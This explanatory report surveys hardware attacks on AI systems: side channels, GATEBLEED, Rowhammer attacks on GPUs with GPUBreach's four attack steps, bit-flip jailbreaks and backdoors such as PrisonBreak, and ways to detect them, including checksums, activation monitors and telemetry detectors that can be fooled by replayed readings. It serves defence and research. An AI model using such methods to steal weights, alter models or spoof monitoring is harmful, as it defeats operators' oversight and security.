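### What power, emissions and timing have revealed

Chips use slightly different amounts of power for different calculations. In simple power analysis, an attacker looks directly at a recording of the chip's power use and can often see where one layer of a model ends and the next begins. Differential power analysis uses many recordings to find a weight. The attacker guesses its value, predicts how the power should vary as the inputs change, and keeps the guess that best fits the recordings. Electromagnetic attacks use the same methods on the radio signals the circuits give off.

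Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, survey attacks on several kinds of hardware.

| Hardware | What the attacker measured | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | Use of a shared cache | Architecture and parameters of image-recognition networks |
| CPU | Power | Architecture |
| GPU shared by several programs | Delays when the GPU switches programs | Architecture and layer sizes |
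| NVIDIA GPU | Electromagnetic emissions | Weights of convolutional layers |
| Custom image-recognition accelerator | Memory accesses | Architecture and parameters, even with encrypted data |
| Reprogrammable chip (FPGA) | Power | Input images and, in one case, a whole model |

BarraCUDA, an electromagnetic attack on NVIDIA GPUs, is the most worrying attack in the survey for model owners because it recovered weights from convolutional layers. But the survey groups it with attacks on embedded devices, the small computers inside cameras, drones and cars. Convolutional layers are typical of image-recognition networks and hold far fewer weights than a large language model. A data-centre GPU also runs thousands of calculations at once, and Mohammadi and colleagues observe that mixed number formats, software optimisation and scheduling add noise to the measurements.

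Distance is another limit, because electromagnetic attacks of this kind use near-field probes, small sensors that an attacker holds close to the chip. Results from these probes are weak evidence of what an antenna outside the server room could pick up. Remote power attacks exist, but those in the survey target FPGAs that several cloud customers share, where the attacker can measure power from inside the same chip.

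These results leave open whether anyone can steal a frontier model through an H100's side channels, especially since IAPS has doubts about how well today's chips are defended. An encryption key might also be easier to recover than the weights, because it is short and the chip uses it repeatedly.

Some side channels can be exploited with software alone. NVIDIA's confidential mode closes a few of them by keeping customers on separate GPUs, but that is not always enough. Mohammadi and colleagues describe Spy in the GPU-box, in which a program on one GPU extracted information about a model on another from delays in a cache that both could use. On CPUs, the TDXRay framework lets the host track which memory an Intel confidential virtual machine uses, down to a single cache line (usually 64 bytes).

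Later chips may create new openings for attack, because makers now build large processors from several smaller chips, called chiplets, in one package. In a May 2026 paper reported by Semiconductor Engineering (2026), researchers used a communications chiplet to pick up signals related to the activity of its neighbour. They don't claim to have recovered a key or a model, but a malicious supplier could place such a sensor inside the package, where a shielded room can't block it.

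### GATEBLEED

Intel's recent server CPUs include a small AI accelerator called AMX, which multiplies matrices. To save power, the CPU switches off parts of AMX when programs stop using it, and switching them back on takes time. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari et al., 2025) found five levels of delay, the longest about 20,000 clock cycles. A program on the same core can time its own AMX instruction to tell how recently another program used the unit. The delay is visible even when AMX runs inside an SGX enclave.

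The time a model takes to run can reveal private information when the model does more work for some inputs than for others. An early-exit network, for example, stops after a few layers if it is confident of the answer. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, so an early exit suggests that the input was one of them.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Early-exit Transformer: was this input in the training data? | 81% accuracy |
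| Early-exit image network | 99.7% accuracy, 0.5% false positives |
| Mixture-of-experts Transformer: which expert handled the input? | 100% accuracy, no false positives |

An attack with the reported 81 per cent figure can still produce mostly false positives when few of the tested records come from the training data. The attack correctly identified 78 per cent of training examples and 84 per cent of other inputs. If an attacker tested 1,000 records, 100 of them from the training data, the attack would flag 78 of those but also 144 of the other 900, so only about a third of the flagged records would be from the training data. The perfect result for experts depends on the experts doing different amounts of work, which isn't true of every model.

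Kalyanapu and colleagues also combined the delay with Spectre, a well-known CPU flaw, to leak data from a victim's memory over a network. They measured a rate of 0.067 bits a second. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take a little over an hour to leak and one gigabyte of weights about 3,800 years, so the leak endangers keys but does not directly endanger weights.

GATEBLEED affects AMX, a unit inside the CPU, not a GPU. The researchers argue that any accelerator that switches parts off to save power could leak similarly, but they tested only AMX. The attack also needs either a program on the victim's core or a way to make the victim's own software reveal the delay. An operator can block the first route by not sharing cores between customers.

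Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update against the most serious variants. The researchers think the most practical defence is to switch AMX off whenever the CPU switches programs, so that every program starts from the same state. This increases power use by 2 to 12 per cent, depending on how often the CPU switches. Hiding a model's confidence scores doesn't help, because the attack doesn't use the model's output.

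### Masking, shuffling and constant-time operation

Masking breaks the link between a secret and the power a chip uses. The chip splits each weight *w* into two numbers, *a* and *b*, that add up to it. It chooses *a* at random each time and computes with the two parts separately:

*w × x = (a × x) + (b × x)*

The chip splits each weight into two parts that individually contain no information about it, so power readings from one part don't reveal the weight. The chip also has to keep the results split, because adding them would reveal the product.

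Masking the weights doubles the number of multiplications, and masking the inputs as well quadruples it. Steps that aren't simple sums and products, such as setting all negative values to zero, need special, slower methods. For the random part of a masked value to hide the secret completely, the arithmetic must also wrap around at a fixed limit, as a clock does, but AI accelerators mostly use floating-point numbers, which don't behave that way. Losing half or more of an accelerator's output is hard to justify when encrypting its links can reduce output by only a few per cent. Masking makes more sense for the circuits that handle keys, although masked encryption engines also take up more chip area.

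Shuffling randomizes the order of the calculations, so the attacker doesn't know which moment in a recording corresponds to which weight. If the chip shuffles 16 operations, the signal at any one moment is on average 16 times weaker. Averaging recordings reduces random noise only by the square root of their number, so the attacker needs about 256 times as many. An attacker who combines all 16 moments needs fewer. Shuffling therefore slows an attack but won't stop a laboratory that can record for weeks.

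Shuffling adds little arithmetic, but it can slow memory access if the chip has to fetch data out of order. It would also disturb the fixed schedule that the low-overhead memory encryption designs depend on. A designer could avoid both problems by shuffling only within a tile already on the chip.

Constant-time software takes the same time and uses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is. AMD recommends this approach in its reply to *TDXRay* and treats the attack as outside its threat model. Constant-time code protects against an observer who sees only times and addresses, but Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from OpenSSL's constant-time signing code because their tap could also recognise repeated values.

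Constant-time operation can greatly increase the computation an AI model needs. An early-exit network would have to run every layer, and a mixture-of-experts model every expert, which would cancel the savings those designs provide. A compromise that requires less computation is to make all experts the same size and use the same number for each token, though an observer of memory addresses could still tell which experts the model used.

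### Better memory encryption

The lasting remedy for the memory-bus attacks is an encryption engine that changes the ciphertext on every write and checks that data is current. On a CPU, this requires the version numbers and trees that server designers left out, with their full overhead, because the shortcuts that reduce this overhead on an AI accelerator don't work on a CPU.

A CPU maker could limit the overhead by applying full protection only to a small region that holds keys, measurements and page tables (the records of which memory belongs to whom), while bulk data keeps the lighter encryption. This would make it much harder to extract the attestation key with TEE.fail or obtain a false measurement with DDRop, but it would require new chips. Chuang and colleagues expect memory taps to remain a threat for the foreseeable future, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a hardware fix as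 unrealistic as of 2026.

### Sealed enclosures, sensors and shielded racks

Until then, owners have to keep attackers away from the hardware or find out when someone has touched it. A tamper-evident seal shows an inspector that someone opened a case. A tamper sensor reacts at once, for instance when a lid switch opens or a drill cuts a mesh of fine wires around the circuit, so the server can erase its keys.

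Enclosures suit small security modules better than AI servers, which need a lot of cooling and frequent repairs. An accelerator also holds plaintext in its compute cores and HBM, so Thiergart and colleagues ask for tamper protection around those parts. The package's design has to include this protection, because a buyer can't add a mesh inside the package afterwards.

Guards and alarms may be too slow by themselves. The intelligence-facility rules that the draft adopts allow five minutes to respond to an alarm where protected material is in the open, and 15 minutes where it is locked away. Someone could install an interposer in three minutes. The guards might still catch the intruder, but they would also have to check the memory slots to know that no interposer had been installed.

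An attacker normally has to shut the server down to fit an interposer, because memory modules can't be removed while it is running. An unexplained restart is therefore a reason to inspect the hardware before the server receives a key again. A new attestation report is not a substitute for this inspection, since the attacker may now be able to forge one. Earlier DDR5 interposers also had to slow the memory bus, which gave defenders another sign of tampering, but DDRop runs at full speed.

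Thiergart and colleagues' draft would require two cleared people near protected hardware at all times, escorts for visitors, and two interlocking doors at every entrance. The main drawbacks are the extra staff and slower repairs. These rules address the attacks that Intel and AMD exclude, as long as two insiders don't work together. They don't help against an interposer that arrives inside a new memory module, so the draft also includes physical inspection of components.

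To keep emissions from leaving the room, the draft requires metal shielding around protected areas and conditioned power supplies, so that nobody can analyse the building's power line. It also bans wireless devices. Racks that process the most valuable models must also meet the US National Security Agency's NSA 94-106 specification. The target is 100 decibels of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion.

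Power cables, coolant pipes and network connections all have to pass through the shield, and a badly made opening can make it ineffective. A dense AI rack needs more of these than ordinary office equipment, so builders should settle the layout before they order the racks. Shielding also doesn't protect against a probe or a malicious component inside the rack.

### Which attacks have an answer

| Attack | What would stop it | What is available today |
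|---|---|---|
| Passive tap on host memory (WireTap, TEE.fail) | Encryption that changes on every write | No fix in current server CPUs; control of physical access and a list of trusted CPUs |
| Active interposer (Battering RAM, DDRop) | A freshness check anchored in the CPU | No complete fix; Intel's stronger integrity setting stops part of DDRop |
| Tracing memory addresses (TDXRay, bus taps) | Memory use that doesn't depend on secrets | Constant-time software, mainly practical for encryption code |
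| GATEBLEED | Keep AMX in one power state, or switch it off between programs | Lenovo firmware for the worst variants; no sharing of cores |
| Timing by another customer on the same GPU | One customer per GPU | NVIDIA's confidential mode |
| Power or electromagnetic probe beside the chip | Masking, shuffling, tamper sensors | Guards and sealed cases; chip-level defences are probably weak |
| Emissions received outside the room | Shielding and conditioned power | Established methods from intelligence facilities, not standard in commercial data centres |
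| Probe inside the package, reading HBM | Encrypted HBM and a tamper-sensing package | No deployed answer in NVIDIA's GPUs, apart from the difficulty of the attack |
| Malicious chiplet inside the package | Trusted suppliers and inspection | No reliable test |

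## Detecting altered weights and faulty computation

Most of the attacks in the previous section steal keys or other secrets. An attacker can also damage a model by changing a few of its bits in memory, in what is called a bit-flip attack. The damaged model keeps running and returns answers in the usual form, so the damage may go unnoticed. A defective chip can do similar harm. Operators need to detect wrong weights and wrong arithmetic, and then determine whether a fault or an attack caused them.

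### How one bit can ruin a model

A 16-bit floating-point number in the common FP16 format has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. For ordinary values:

*value = ± 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 15)*

A weight of 1/64, or 2^−6, has a stored exponent of 9, which is 01001 in binary. If the first of those bits flips, the exponent becomes 11001, or 25, and the weight becomes 2^10, or 1,024, which is 65,536 times its original value. A flip in the last fraction bit would change the weight by only about a tenth of one per cent.

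Each unit in a neural network adds up many products of weights and inputs. A weight of 1,024 can swamp all the others, and the next layer then computes with the bad result. The effect is larger in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits, where the same flip would turn 1/64 into about 5 × 10^36.

Attackers can find the most damaging bits to flip with Progressive Bit Search, which uses the model's gradients, a measure of how strongly each weight affects its errors. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which 13 flips among 93 million bits cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent. It also cites an attack that ruined Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, with fewer than ten flips.

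An attacker can also change a model's behaviour in a chosen way by flipping specific bits. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites PrisonBreak, which uses at most 25 bit flips to jailbreak language models, so that they comply with requests they would normally refuse. It also cites an attack that uses a single flip to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off.

Random flips damage a network much less reliably than chosen ones. Sateesan and Dushku (2026), in *TERMon*, flipped random bits in a small image-recognition network with 32-bit weights. One copy lost 72.7 percentage points of accuracy after 10 flips, while another lost nothing after 200. When they stored the weights as 8-bit or 4-bit integers, even 500 random flips did little harm, because an integer has no exponent and stays within a fixed range when a bit flips. But integers don't protect against chosen flips.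 The ResNet-18 that lost all its accuracy to 13 flips also had weights in a compressed format.

### Rowhammer attacks on GPUs

Rowhammer lets an attacker use software to flip bits in memory. A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and arranges the cells in rows. Repeatedly opening one row drains charge from the rows beside it. If a cell loses enough charge before the chip next refreshes it, its bit flips. The attacker never reads or writes the damaged row, so ordinary access control doesn't prevent the flip.

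GDDR6, the memory on many workstation GPUs, refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds. It also tracks the rows that programs open most often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. The tracker has room for only a few rows, so attackers also open decoy rows to fill it.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first of these attacks on NVIDIA GPUs, and four more followed in 2026. Lin, Qu and colleagues collected the flip rates below from each paper. These rates are extrapolations from the few memory banks that each team tested.

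| Attack | Cards | Flips per gigabyte | What the attacker gained | Did ECC stop it? | Did the IOMMU stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | 16 | Lower accuracy in another user's model | Yes | Not relevant; the attack stayed on the GPU |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | RTX A6000 | 758 | Read and write access to all host memory | Yes | The attack needed it off |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 18 on the A6000 | Control of GPU and host memory | Yes | The attack needed it off |
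| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | 45 | Keys and weights from the GPU; full control of the host | Yes | No |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 73,000 to 378,000 | Full control of the host | No, on the A6000 | Only in part |

GPUHammer damaged the weights directly. The later attacks instead corrupt the GPU's page tables, which record where in physical memory each program's data is. In Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, the attack proceeds in four steps:

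1. The attacker finds a row in which a particular bit flips reliably.
2. By filling the GPU's memory and watching the timing, the attacker gets the driver to place one of the attacker's own page tables in that row.
3. The attacker hammers the neighbouring rows until an entry in the table points to the wrong place.
4. The attacker gets the driver to put a second page table in that place.

The attacker's program can now edit its own page table, which lets it read or change anything in GPU memory. Lin, Yan and colleagues used this to steal secret keys from an NVIDIA encryption library and to leak the weights of a language model. They also changed one branch instruction in NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication library, which cut the accuracy of models from as much as 80 per cent to zero. This attack left the weights intact, so checking only the weights would not have detected it.

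GDDRHammer and GeForge work similarly. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), GDDRHammer corrupts the last level of the page table, while GeForge corrupts the directory that points to it. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that GeForge's team found 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000.

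An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) is a circuit on the host that limits which host memory a device can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge took over the host with the IOMMU switched off, which is a common default in Ubuntu Linux. That setting helps the attacker, although Tom's Hardware writes that GeForge works "even when" the IOMMU is off. GPUBreach succeeded with the IOMMU on, because it corrupted driver data that the GPU has permission to write. The corrupted data then made the driver itself write to the wrong places in host memory.

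### What these results mean for HBM

All these attacks worked on cards with GDDR6, whereas data-centre accelerators such as the H100 use HBM. Lin, Qu and colleagues found no bit flips on the HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 cards they tested. When GPUBreach appeared, nobody had published a Rowhammer attack on an HBM GPU.

That is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers had tuned their access patterns to the defences in one generation of GDDR6, and a different pattern might work on HBM. One part of the technique, which prevents the GPU from merging repeated memory requests, appears to work on the A30, an HBM card. NVIDIA's security notice suggests that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected. HBM3 chips correct some errors internally, but researchers have defeated similar correction in DDR5.

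The immediate risk is therefore to workstations and cheaper cloud GPUs. The attacker must also be able to run code on the card, and NVIDIA's confidential mode prevents other customers from sharing the card.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits with the data. When the GPU reads the data, it recomputes the check bits and can repair a small error. NVIDIA recommends ECC as the main defence against Rowhammer. On GDDR6 cards, ECC takes 6.25 per cent of the memory and slows programs by up to 10 per cent. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default.

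NVIDIA doesn't publish its error-correcting code, but Lin, Qu and colleagues inferred from the errors they caused that the GPU keeps one check byte for every 16 bytes of data.

| Flipped bits in 16 bytes | What the GPU does |
|---|---|
| One | Corrects the bit and adds one to a counter |
| Two | Detects the error, can't repair it, and stops all programs |
| Three | May mistake them for one flip, "correct" a fourth bit and carry on |

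This description can't be exact, because correcting every single flip and detecting every double flip in 16 bytes requires at least nine check bits, one more than a byte holds. Either the GPU combines its check bytes in some way, or some double flips also go unnoticed.

ECC stopped the first four attacks because they rarely flipped two bits close together. GPUThor produced far more flips. Earlier attacks opened the target row about as often as each decoy row. Repeating requests for the target row within one group of threads doesn't help, because the GPU merges them, so Lin, Qu and colleagues spread the requests over several groups. They also found that the memory performed extra refreshes about once in every 72 refresh intervals, and timed their pattern to match. These changes let them open the target row 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. With ECC off, they could take over an A6000 in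 about a minute, compared with 22 hours using GPUHammer's pattern.

They then switched ECC on and hammered four banks of the A6000. This caused 94 double flips, about one per hour of hammering, which the GPU detected but couldn't correct, and one triple flip that it didn't detect. Both kinds gave them control of the host. After a double flip, the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds, and the attack needed less than one millisecond to overwrite the host's record of the program's privileges. This worked only with the IOMMU off. After the triple flip, the program kept running normally, and the attack succeeded even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

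The evidence against ECC comes from one card, and the worst result came from a single triple flip. But the researchers found two triple flips in the banks they tested on the A5000, where they didn't have permission to enable ECC, and nearly six times as many double flips as on the A6000. Operators should still turn ECC on, because it stops the simpler attacks and makes GPUThor take days instead of a minute.

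According to Rahaman and colleagues, the number of check bits in an error-correcting code grows in proportion to the number of flips it can correct. With a standard family of codes, correcting four flips in 16 bytes would take about 32 check bits, a quarter as much space as the data. The authentication tags used in memory encryption would detect any number of flips but couldn't correct them.

ECC also gives operators a warning, because the GPU counts the errors it corrects. An attacker who spends days looking for weak bits usually raises that count. But the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Ordinary users can also read it, so attackers can use it to find where their hammering works.

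### Checksums and hashes of weights

Weights shouldn't change during inference, so an operator can compute a short summary of them in advance, then recompute it later and compare the two. The simplest summary is a sum. If an attacker flips a bit in one of 512 weights, the sum of all 512 changes. But an attacker can easily defeat a plain sum by raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount.

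Sateesan and Dushku describe two methods that make it harder to alter weights undetected. RADAR mixes weights from different places into each group and masks them before adding them up, so an attacker can't easily tell which changes would cancel out. If a group fails the check, RADAR sets all its weights to zero, which does less harm than leaving one huge weight. HASHTAG computes hashes of the most vulnerable layers during inference. A cryptographic hash of every layer would be stricter, because an attacker couldn't feasibly find a second set of weights with the same hash, but it would take more computing.

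An H100 could read 80 gigabytes of weights in about 27 milliseconds. It has to read them anyway to produce each token, so a simple checksum could use the same pass. Checking less often takes less computation but leaves more time in which the service may give bad answers.

The operator should keep the reference checksums outside the GPU's memory, because an attacker with GPUBreach's access could otherwise change the weights and the checksums together. That attacker could also tamper with the checking program, so a careful operator would sometimes copy the weights to another machine and check them there. During training, the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed reference to compare them with.

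### Defective chips and repeated computation

Silent data corruption is a wrong result that raises no error. In *GPUThor*, the term refers to bit flips that get past ECC, but engineers also use it for wrong results from defective processors. A multiplier may wear out or have a manufacturing flaw that testing missed. It then gives wrong answers for certain numbers, or only at certain temperatures or voltages. ECC doesn't catch these errors because the memory stores the wrong answer with valid check bits, and checksums of the weights don't catch them because the weights are correct.

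A single multiplication error during inference usually affects one answer, but during training it can do lasting damage because the GPUs combine their results after each step, which spreads the error to every copy of the model.

The direct way to detect such mistakes is to do the work twice and compare the results. This doubles the computation, and a third run is needed to show which result was wrong. The runs should use different GPUs, since a defective chip may repeat its mistake, and each GPU should load its own copy of the weights. Both GPUs must add numbers in the same order, because floating-point rounding otherwise produces small differences. An operator who can't repeat every request can repeat a random sample. This will eventually expose a chip that often makes mistakes, but it may miss a rare mistake.

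Matrix multiplication allows a cheaper check. Suppose a layer multiplies its weight matrix *W* by an input *x* to get an output *y*. The operator adds up each column of *W* in advance to get a single row of sums, *s*. If the arithmetic is right:

*s × x = the sum of all the numbers in y*

For a layer with 4,096 outputs, this adds roughly one row of multiplication to the existing 4,096. Because *s* comes from the clean weights, the check also detects later changes to the weights. Floating-point rounding prevents the two sides from agreeing exactly, so the check has to allow a small difference and will miss any error smaller than that.

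Operators can also run calculations with known answers on idle GPUs. These tests are best at finding permanent defects. They can miss a fault that appears only when the chip is hot and busy, so they should include some long, heavy workloads.

### TERMon: checking activations against normal ranges

Activation monitors look for signs of damage in the numbers a model produces as it runs. They can detect a problem in a weight, a program or a circuit if it changes the model's behavior.

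TERMon, by Sateesan and Dushku of Aalborg University, checks eight measurements for each input. Two describe the input, three describe the activations inside the network, and three describe the model's confidence in its answer. The researchers ran 50,000 clean examples through the network and recorded each measurement's normal range for each image class. TERMon flags an inference if any measurement falls outside the range for the predicted class.

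The test used one network with about 600,000 weights, which sorts small images into ten classes. The clean network triggered a flag on 1.03 per cent of 8,000 test images. The researchers then made 18 damaged copies by flipping between 1 and 500 random bits.

| Damaged copies with 32-bit weights | Loss of accuracy | Share of inferences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 8 harmless | At most 0.1 percentage points | 1.0 to 1.1% |
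| 10 harmful | 49.6 to 73.7 percentage points | 66.5 to 100%, average 88.1% |

The 66.5 per cent flag rate is for the harmful copy that was hardest to detect, so TERMon could have identified all ten after a few inferences. However, the copies came from only three sequences of random flips, and the researchers didn't test flips chosen by an attacker. When they tested 8-bit floating-point weights, all five harmful copies contained a "not a number" value, which a much simpler check would have found.

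TERMon raises an alarm when two of the last three inferences have flags. If it flags each inference with probability *p*, the chance of an alarm in any three is:

*3p²(1 − p) + p³*

This gives 74 per cent for the least obvious harmful copy, rising to at least 99 per cent within twelve inferences. It gives about 1 in 3,100 for the clean network, or a false alarm roughly every five minutes at ten inferences a second. Requiring four flags out of six would cut this to about one every eleven days, and would still catch the same harmful copy within twelve inferences 94 per cent of the time. These figures assume that flags occur independently, but difficult images often arrive together, so false alarms could be more frequent.

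TERMon is much worse at detecting adversarial inputs, images altered slightly to fool the model. It flagged 16.1 per cent of successful attacks of one common type and 1.3 per cent of another, hardly more than its false-positive rate. It also flagged only 13.6 per cent of pictures from an unfamiliar dataset. Sateesan and Dushku don't recommend it for either purpose.

On an FPGA, the decision circuit used 3,733 logic cells (7 per cent of the device) and produced its result in two clock cycles. The paper doesn't give an area for a finished chip. An ordinary processor beside the circuit ran the network and took the eight measurements, so a complete monitor would need more resources than these figures show.

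### BARE-AI: a trained detector and a repair step

Rahaman and colleagues' BARE-AI uses counters inside the accelerator to record statistics for every layer, such as the average activation, the share of zeros and the spread of values. A small classifier, trained on both clean and attacked models, then checks whether the pattern looks normal.

They tested six image networks and three language models, the largest with about a billion weights. They report detection accuracy of up to 98 per cent for several image networks. For the language models, accuracy ranged from 74 per cent for BERT-Large to 95 per cent for an 8-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B. Results also depended on which part of a 32-bit weight the attacker changed.

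| Flipped bit | Detection accuracy | False positives | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95 to 98% | 2 to 3% | 1 to 2% |
| Sign | 90 to 93% | 5% | 5 to 7% |
| Fraction | 70 to 75% | 10 to 15% | 15 to 20% |

Fraction flips barely change the weight, so they are hard to detect and do little damage. BARE-AI still detected at least 93.8 per cent of attacks when the attackers knew which statistics it uses and tried to keep them normal.

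BARE-AI's overhead looks modest. In a 28-nanometre process, it would occupy 0.08 to 0.26 square millimetres, depending on the network, which is less than 4 per cent of the estimated area of a small accelerator. It would add about 3 per cent to energy use and 10 per cent to running time, though with fewer counters the added running time would be 6 per cent.

But the accuracy and area figures come from different detectors. Rahaman and colleagues measured accuracy with a combination of three large classifiers running in software on a GPU, and area with a tiny neural network of 28 units, whose accuracy they don't report. The software version's most useful signals also include the model's loss, which can't be calculated for a live request because nobody yet knows the right answer. The 98 per cent figure therefore shows what the method might achieve rather than how a chip performs.

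After an alarm, BARE-AI finds the layers whose statistics have shifted most and looks for weights far from the layer's average:

*z = (weight − clean average) / clean standard deviation*

If *z* is too far above or below zero, BARE-AI replaces the weight with the average. In a layer with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, the weight that jumped from 1/64 to 1,024 would have a *z* of 51,200. BARE-AI would set it to zero, which is close to its original value.

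| Model | Before the attack | After the attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (20 flips) | 75.3% | 5.2% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (100 flips) | 67.3% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| BERT-Large (200 flips) | 91.0% | 1.25% | 9% |

The repair barely helps the language models, which Rahaman and colleagues attribute to errors that build up over many layers. Sign flips are hard to repair even in image networks. After 100 sign flips, repair raised ResNet-18's accuracy only from 29.3 to 46.9 per cent, compared with 93.1 per cent before the attack. This is probably because flipping a weight's sign leaves it about as far from an average near zero as it was before. The formula can't distinguish a flipped weight from a large unaltered one, so the repair may erase both. Another table in the paper gives 94.1 per cent after repair for what appears to be the same attack, which is higher than the original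 accuracy and can't be right if it measures the same thing.

A data centre can reload the weights from a verified copy, which is better than repairing them as BARE-AI does. BARE-AI's repair makes more sense for a drone or a sensor with no such copy at hand, and activation monitors in general also suit such devices better. Sateesan and Dushku point out that a monitor that ignores harmless bit flips is useful where recovery is difficult, as it is on a satellite. Where reloading takes seconds, an operator can respond to every changed bit, and checksums are simpler and stricter than monitors. Monitors could still help a data centre detect attacks on its software, such as GPUBreach's altered instruction, but neither team tested this or a model close to the size of a frontier system.

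### How to tell a fault from an attack

No single reading separates the two, but several together can make one cause much more likely.

| Evidence | More likely a fault | More likely an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Where the errors appear | On one GPU, whoever is using it | On several GPUs, whenever one customer's jobs run there |
| Corrected memory errors | A few, or many at one address | A sudden rise across many rows |
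| Changed bits in the weights | Scattered, mostly harmless | Few, in the weights that matter most |
| Calculations with known answers | Some fail | All pass |
| Weights changed, no memory errors recorded | Unlikely | Software has overwritten them |

The changed bits are often the best evidence of whether the damage was deliberate, and an operator can find them by comparing the damaged weights with a clean copy. Random flips rarely ruin a model with 8-bit integer weights, so if a dozen flips have ruined one, someone probably chose them. The inference is weaker for floating-point weights, because one accidental flip in an exponent can ruin a model.

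The last row of the table follows from how ECC works. When a program writes to memory, the GPU computes new check bits to match. An attacker with write access can therefore change any weight without causing a memory error.

Some attacks produce the same symptoms as worn-out hardware. On the GPUs that Lin, Qu and colleagues tested, each uncorrectable error makes the GPU retire a row of memory and use a spare. Each bank has eight spares, and after the ninth error the GPU reports a failure that qualifies it for replacement under warranty. The researchers reached that point on the A6000 in 18 hours. An operator who returns such a card without checking who had been using it may send away the evidence and give the attacker a new card to attack.

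Investigators should save the altered weights before anyone reloads the model, if the GPU is still usable. After an uncorrectable error, the GPU is unusable until it is reset, so the weights can't be saved. The driver still records the position of the error in the host's system log, so the operator can match it against the list of jobs running at the time.

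## Detecting hostile workloads from counters, power and temperature

An intruder might use a GPU to mine cryptocurrency, copy weights to the host, or fine-tune a stolen model on a server meant for inference. Checksums and activation monitors, which can reveal a damaged model, don't detect this misuse. But each of these activities changes the GPU's power draw, its temperature or the amount of data crossing its links. An operator can search these readings, called telemetry, for hostile work without looking at the model or its data.

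Much of the research comes from people who want governments to be able to verify agreements on AI training, so the hostile workload in their tests is usually training disguised as something else. A cloud provider has the same problem when a customer hides what a rented GPU is doing.

### How to build a detector

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, describe a detector that separates training from everything else a GPU might do. They built it in five steps:

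1. **Choose the signals.** They took nine readings once a second from NVML, NVIDIA's library for managing GPUs: GPU and memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Taking these readings doesn't slow the job. An earlier project, WAVE, used a detailed profiler instead, which added 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time.
2. **Record known work.** They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. These included training, inference, rendering, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and idle periods.
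3. **Fit a model.** They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and summarised each one by features such as average power and whether the readings rose and fell in a regular rhythm. A random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote, learned which patterns indicate training.
4. **Set a threshold.** The forest estimates the probability that a window shows training. A regulator might raise an alarm at a low probability, while a cloud provider that doesn't want to accuse its customers would choose a higher one.
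5. **Test on unseen work.** They kept all the windows from one run together, either for fitting or for testing. Otherwise, the test would have contained near-copies of windows the forest had already seen.

The detector was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It caught 98.9 per cent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others. These figures cover 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so they must include most of the 421 runs with disguised training, although Rahman and Tajdari present them as results for undisguised work.

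They also tested the detector on GPU models that were not in its training data. It made no mistakes on eight of the nine and was over 99 per cent accurate on the B200. However, the training data included many of the same programs running on other GPUs, so this mainly shows that the detector can recognise a familiar program on an unfamiliar chip. A version fitted to a single consumer card often had an error rate above 50 per cent on data-centre GPUs.

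An operator who has no examples of attacks can record normal work and flag whatever differs from it. This approach, called anomaly detection, could catch an attack that nobody has seen before. It will also flag new models and software updates, so the operator has to record normal work again after each change.

### Where the monitor can sit

Telemetry is easiest to read from host software, but anyone who controls the host can falsify it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that an operator could replay readings from a permitted job while running a hidden one. Improving the detector would not help, because the readings would be false.

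Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume three protections that software alone can't provide. The monitor must read the counters through a path the host can't tamper with. The hardware must sign the readings and include a nonce, so nobody can substitute old ones. The monitoring program also needs secure boot and attestation, or an attacker could install a version that labels everything as inference. These protections matter less against an ordinary cloud customer, who controls only the programs on the rented GPU.

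A monitor on the network card is harder to reach from the host. The security company Trend Micro sells one that runs on NVIDIA's BlueField, a network card with its own processor. NVIDIA software on the card reads the host's memory and looks for signs of stolen passwords or remote control by an intruder. Trend Micro claims that the monitor uses none of the host's computing power and stays invisible even to attackers who control the host. The company gives no detection rate, false-positive rate or test results to support this.

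The card reads only the operating system's own records, so it can't identify what the GPU is computing. It also can't inspect the private memory of a confidential virtual machine (CVM). It would still detect traffic leaving the server, which makes it more useful against theft than against hidden training.

Ordinary network monitoring may not work between the GPUs in a training cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that methods from office IT may not keep up with the volume of traffic. Accelerator networks also lack points where a monitor could inspect that traffic.

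The BMC, the small computer that technicians use to manage a server remotely, can read a GPU's temperature and, on an ordinary server, its performance counters. It keeps working when the host's operating system fails, but it is also an attractive target. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that an attacker who compromises BMCs may be able to spread across a whole cluster.

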